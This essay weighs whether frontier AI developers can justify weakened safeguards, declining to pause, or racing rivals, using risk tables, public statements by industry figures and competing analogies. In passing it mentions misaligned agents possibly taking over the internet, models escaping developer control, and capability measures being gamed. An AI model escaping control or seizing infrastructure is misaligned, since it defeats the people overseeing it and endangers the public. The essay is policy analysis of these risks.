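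Governments have taken a few small steps. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators, and that Washington and Beijing set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would go further by adding speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over the whole job of building their successors. Congress hasn't passed such a law, and President Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation. Trump said that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", a ruin argument that the companies themselves weren't making.

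Under OpenAI's November 30 proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit on AI's abilities, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

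Any such limit needs a measure that rivals can check. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported a week earlier that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to base limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gave it one in two would have a perplexity of 2. Developers might agree not to go below a set perplexity until they have shown that their safeguards work.

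Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became much better at hacking.

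Kaplan's criticism seems right as far as it goes, but two rivals publicly comparing measurements are much closer to a common rule than they were in February. The pressure not to pause is therefore probably avoidable in part. Companies that wanted a common rule against foreign bribery needed twenty years to get one. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If that's even roughly right, developers don't have years to negotiate, and any developer serious about joint limits would have to accept an imperfect measure soon.

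### Would restraint make anyone safer?

The developers' central argument is that pausing would be futile. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, which a developer can spare only if it has a lead over its competitors and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

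Hypothetical figures show what a developer making this argument has to prove. Suppose its models have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it uses strong safeguards and a 2 percent chance if it uses weak ones. Its rival uses weak safeguards on a more dangerous model, which has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What the developer does | Risk from developer | Risk from rival | Total |
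|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps strong safeguards | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Matches the rival's weak safeguards | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Keeps strong safeguards, but the rival becomes more dangerous as a result | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Pauses alone, and the rival is unaffected | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Pauses alone, but the rival becomes more dangerous as a result | 0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Adding the risks slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, since both could happen. If the two are independent, that chance is 3.49 percent with strong safeguards and 4.94 percent with weak ones, so the sum is close enough.

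Matching adds 1.5 points, so it lowers the total only if keeping the filter would add more than 1.5 points elsewhere. Here, that would mean raising the rival's risk by more than half, and it's hard to see how keeping a filter could do that. Customers who dislike the filter might switch to the rival, but the developer would have to lose more than 60 percent of its customers before matching became the safer choice. This assumes that the two companies are the same size and that the risk from each is proportional to its number of customers. For every tenth of its customers that the developer lost, its own risk would then fall by 0.05 points and the rival's would rise by 0.3.

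The exception for careless rivals in Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". In the example, however, the developer's incremental risk is 30 percent of the total risk after matching.

The sum treats the two companies' risks as separate, which is reasonable for accidents. If two developers each train a model that might escape their control, a second weakly guarded model adds a second chance of disaster. Deliberate misuse is different, because a terrorist who wants to make a toxin needs only one helpful model. If 1.2 of the 1.5 extra points come from people who could already get the same help from the rival, matching would add only 0.3 points, and a much smaller effect elsewhere could be enough to outweigh it. This is the best case for an exception like OpenAI's, but it applies only to misuse safeguards that a rival's released model has already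 made nearly useless.

Declining to pause is easier to defend on these figures. A developer with strong safeguards removes only 0.5 percentage points of risk by pausing. If the rival's risk then rises from 3 percent to above 3.5 percent, the pause increases the overall risk. An increase that small could plausibly happen if the careful developer's customers, researchers and influence went to the careless one.

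But this defense depends on the safeguards. A developer that had already matched its rival's safeguards would remove only 2 points by stopping, so its case for staying would be much weaker. A developer that weakens its safeguards to stay in the race gives up part of its reason for being in it.

Continuing to compete can also make rivals more dangerous. Amodei admits that a company that is ahead "also accelerates the field". If pressure from the careful developer makes the rival hurry, and this accounts for half a percentage point of the rival's 3 percent risk, then pausing removes one percentage point in total. Irving's version of the pause might remove more if the rival also paused. If it didn't, the developer could start again after a few months.

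Nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within half a point, but some of the argument's steps can be tested:

- When a developer adds a filter, its sales records show how many customers leave, and rivals' records show how many arrive. Security researchers can check whether people whom one model turns away succeed with another.
- When a developer delays a model, its rivals may speed up, slow down or keep to their schedules. Evaluators inside each company could compare the dates planned beforehand with what happened. Anthropic's six-week training delay is an opportunity to do this.
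- When a developer adopts a costly safeguard, its rivals may copy it. If they usually do, holding firm lowers the rival's figure in the table instead of raising it.

On the last point, the existing evidence goes against the developers. CA23 (2026) mostly criticizes Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz lists among the successes of Anthropic's original policy that it led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and that lawmakers later turned the idea into legislation. Amodei's experience with recruits who turned down other companies supports the same conclusion.

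A company can't easily argue both that its good example changes the industry and that its restraint would change nothing. Amodei can reply that a leading company's example has more influence, so Anthropic must stay in the lead. That is a reason to keep developing AI, but it doesn't justify copying a rival's weaker safeguards, because a leading company's bad example has more influence too.

The futility defense therefore very likely fails to justify weaker safeguards on how developers train and control their models. It might justify dropping a particular misuse filter that a rival has already made pointless. Whether it justifies declining to pause is an open question. The argument is coherent and the threshold is low, but no developer has produced evidence that its pause would make its rivals more dangerous, and Green would demand proof beyond reasonable doubt.

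### Who would bear the risk?

Developers defend themselves by saying that outsiders stand to gain, and rarely by saying that outsiders don't matter. In the September essay, Amodei suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay could lead to a great many deaths.

If the catastrophe in the table would kill a million people, an extra 1.5 percentage points of risk amount to 15,000 expected deaths. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, a cure that came two weeks sooner would save about 19,000 more people. On these numbers, a developer that weakened its safeguards to bring the cure forward by two weeks would seem to do more good than harm.

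But the developer has also said that its rivals would build whatever it doesn't. If so, they would presumably build the medical research tools too, and most of the 19,000 would be saved without the developer's help. A company that counts its rivals as replacements when it estimates the harm has to count them when it estimates the benefit too. The risks and benefits may also fall on different people, and nobody has asked those who would bear the risk. Some are children who, like the infants in Green's formula case, had no say and would get little from the company's success.

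The worst outcomes are worse than a million deaths. Altman and Brockman have said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it decided AI couldn't be built safely. Neither statement makes an exception for a rival that would build it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accept that at some level of danger, the fact that others will continue is no longer a good enough reason to continue themselves. They disagree with Mowshowitz and Bengio partly about whether AI is already that dangerous. Decker thinks it isn't, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. That would make continuing less dangerous, but it would also weaken the argument that careful companies must hurry to stay ahead of a disaster.

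Matching a rival can also wrong other developers. OpenAI's exception requires it to stay more protective than the rival that dropped its safeguards, but a third developer might still be paying for stronger safeguards than OpenAI's, and would lose customers to both companies. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's rewrite to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those that want to go ahead regardless.

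A developer that declines to pause isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint if everybody else is continuing too. That may have changed slightly in November, when Anthropic delayed its next training run. A rival that used the weeks of delay to overtake Anthropic would be profiting from its restraint, which Kavka would see as much closer to offense than to self-defense.

Weakening a safeguard against catastrophe fails this test most clearly, because the potential harm is enormous and falls on strangers, while the company gains some market share. Continuing with strong safeguards also fails if the danger is as high as Mowshowitz fears. If the figures in the table are closer to the truth, continuing may be defensible, because half a point of extra risk might allow a larger reduction elsewhere. Confidence in either judgment about continuing can only be low while informed people disagree so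 widely about the danger.

### Could every developer give the same reason?

Anthropic published its reasons for rewriting its policy, and OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes, so neither company is hiding its argument. But the publicity test also requires the argument to remain a good one when all developers know they may rely on it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks it doesn't. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Alexander's fallback as a plan in which the careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. He compares this with openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race. The tone is very different, but under both plans the people who think they are the good guys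 should build powerful AI as fast as they can.

Buterin then uses Alexander's earlier argument for "asymmetric weapons" against him. These are methods, such as honest debate, that help people more when they are right. Racing, by contrast, works equally well for anyone with enough computing power. Buterin's standard is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, which is close to Green's public rule. A rule that lets developers race if they believe they are the most careful would let nearly all of them race.

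Alexander replied that he too prefers a mutual pause, with a pause among the careful companies as his second choice. He denies only that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. Pace (2026) quotes his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

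Pace offers different analogies. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the company's own people are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies.

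The two sets of analogies differ in whether the careful side's weapon protects anybody. Ukraine's army defends Ukrainians from the invader, and a nuclear arsenal may deter an attack, but a second doomsday device doesn't make the first one safer. A careful developer's AI would resemble Ukraine's army if it could find and stop a rival's dangerous systems, or if its lead allowed time for research that everybody could use. It would resemble the doomsday device if it was itself likely to escape control. Pace's Mexican example also includes a government that can arrest both groups. Frontier AI developers don't yet face such an authority, though the proposals for joint limits would help create one.

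Alexander's fallback also requires the careful companies to have a lead they can use for safety work. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. If five developers are a few weeks apart and each intends to release its model just before the others catch up, each has a reason to release early, which leaves very little time for safety work. The plan would work best if only one developer followed it, which counts against it as a public rule.

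A rule that lets any developer weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker most likely fails the publicity test, because each company that did so would give the next a justification for doing the same. A narrower rule might pass. It would let a developer continue developing AI only while it kept strong safeguards that outsiders could check, supported a common limit and said what would make it stop. If every developer followed that rule, the race would be much safer. Anthropic's current policy includes parts of it, such as outside reviews, but lets the company decide when to stop.

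### What do the leaders owe?

Kavka argued that prominent companies have a special duty not to break rules when others will copy them. Amodei has more or less accepted the premise that other companies copy prominent ones, because he bases Anthropic's strategy on influencing others by example. Mowshowitz's October post quotes him as saying that this influence is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier.

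If a company stays at the frontier to influence others, it should use that influence even when doing so is expensive. Calvin's list suggests that Anthropic has sometimes used its position for other things. The list includes heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei defended the spending as ordinary business and the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility, but accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. Amodei also lists many sacrifices the company has made, and some of them, such as supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, are what one would want from a leader.

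Calvin also listed a comment Anthropic made after the White House accord, "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better too. The claim is doubtful even on his own account, since he writes in a note to the November essay that setting an example still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. A developer that believed this could accept a delay of a few weeks, but one that believed it could do no good from second place would have a reason to treat every safeguard that slowed it down as a threat.

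OpenAI has a similar duty. Its offer to accept limits would set a stronger example if it first followed one itself for a few months, as Irving suggests, and published the results. Smaller developers have a weaker duty because fewer companies watch them, but they can't use the leaders' failures to justify dropping their own safeguards.

In the spring, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks may be too short to count, but the pause might meet his condition if Anthropic extends it in January while its rivals are still training.
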